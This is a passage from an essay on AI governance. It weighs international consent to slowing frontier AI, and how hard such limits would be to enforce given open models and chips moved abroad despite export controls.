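Consent is harder to establish across countries. Americans are about 4 percent of the world's population, so even a unanimous American vote for fast development wouldn't show that the people exposed to the danger had agreed. Attitudes also vary widely between countries. In a 2025 Pew survey, half of Americans were more worried than excited about AI, compared with 16 percent of South Koreans.

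The governments that matter most have shown little interest in a slowdown. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected the idea because "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* called Amodei's essay an attempt to hold back China's AI. China's suspicion is understandable, because Amodei wants it to cooperate on safety while the United States keeps restricting its supply of chips.

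A country that stays out of an agreement has no right to endanger everybody else. But it deserves a real part in writing the rules and a share of the benefits, especially if the rules stop it from building its own models. Carlsmith worries that global limits could leave very few people in control of AI, or give authoritarian states an advantage if only democracies obey. Both dangers are good reasons to start with limits that are easy to reverse.

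### Would a limit on frontier AI work?

Seat-belt laws worked because police could see when people broke them, obeying took seconds, and nobody profited from disobeying. These conditions hold only partly for frontier AI.

#### Enforcement

An unauthorised training run needs a large data centre, so inspectors could notice it more easily than a bootlegger's still. But *Pacing the Frontier* mainly warns about AI doing research inside a company, where outsiders can't see it. Limiting the speed of that research would require measuring its progress, which is much harder than measuring the speed of a car.

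Embedded evaluators could help if they get full access, but a law can easily produce paperwork instead. thezvi notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's SB 53 and keeps its own policy alongside it.

Obeying would also be expensive, so a developer that expects to earn billions from its next model would pay a small fine instead. The penalty would have to be large, or officials would need the power to stop the work.

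#### Substitutes

Someone who can't get the newest model can use an older one or download a free one. This makes a limit easier for most people to tolerate, since last year's model still writes letters and software. But because criminals can use the same substitutes, a limit can only delay new dangers, not remove those that existing models already pose. If free models are a year behind the frontier, a rule that covers only the leading companies delays new dangers by about a year.

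A stricter rule would have to cover free models too, which would be unpopular. Willison notes that an open letter defending them came out in the same weeks as *Pacing the Frontier*. Anthropic did not sign the letter, but says it has never asked for a ban on such models. It wants governments to act against rivals that train their models on another model's answers on an industrial scale. That would slow the free substitutes down without outlawing them.

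#### Evasion abroad

During Prohibition, smugglers brought whisky in from Canada. AI developers could similarly evade a limit by moving chips or computing work abroad. Export controls already show how this could happen. Lau and colleagues describe allegations that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company, helped supply China with restricted chips. Chinese developers could also legally rent such chips in data centres abroad until the Commerce Department issued a rule about this loophole on 16 November. A week later, the department restricted trade with Megaspeed and six other companies.

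Smuggling enough chips to train a frontier model is still much harder than smuggling whisky. The few companies that make these chips are in the United States and allied countries, whose governments could make large-scale evasion slow and expensive.

American law doesn't apply in China, so the United States would need an agreement with China. Its best bargaining tool is probably the chips. By May the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped. The United States could instead offer chips in return for limits that inspectors can check, but the chips would give Chinese developers the means to break the agreement later. Amodei would keep the export controls during negotiations, which avoids that danger but leaves the United States with less to offer.
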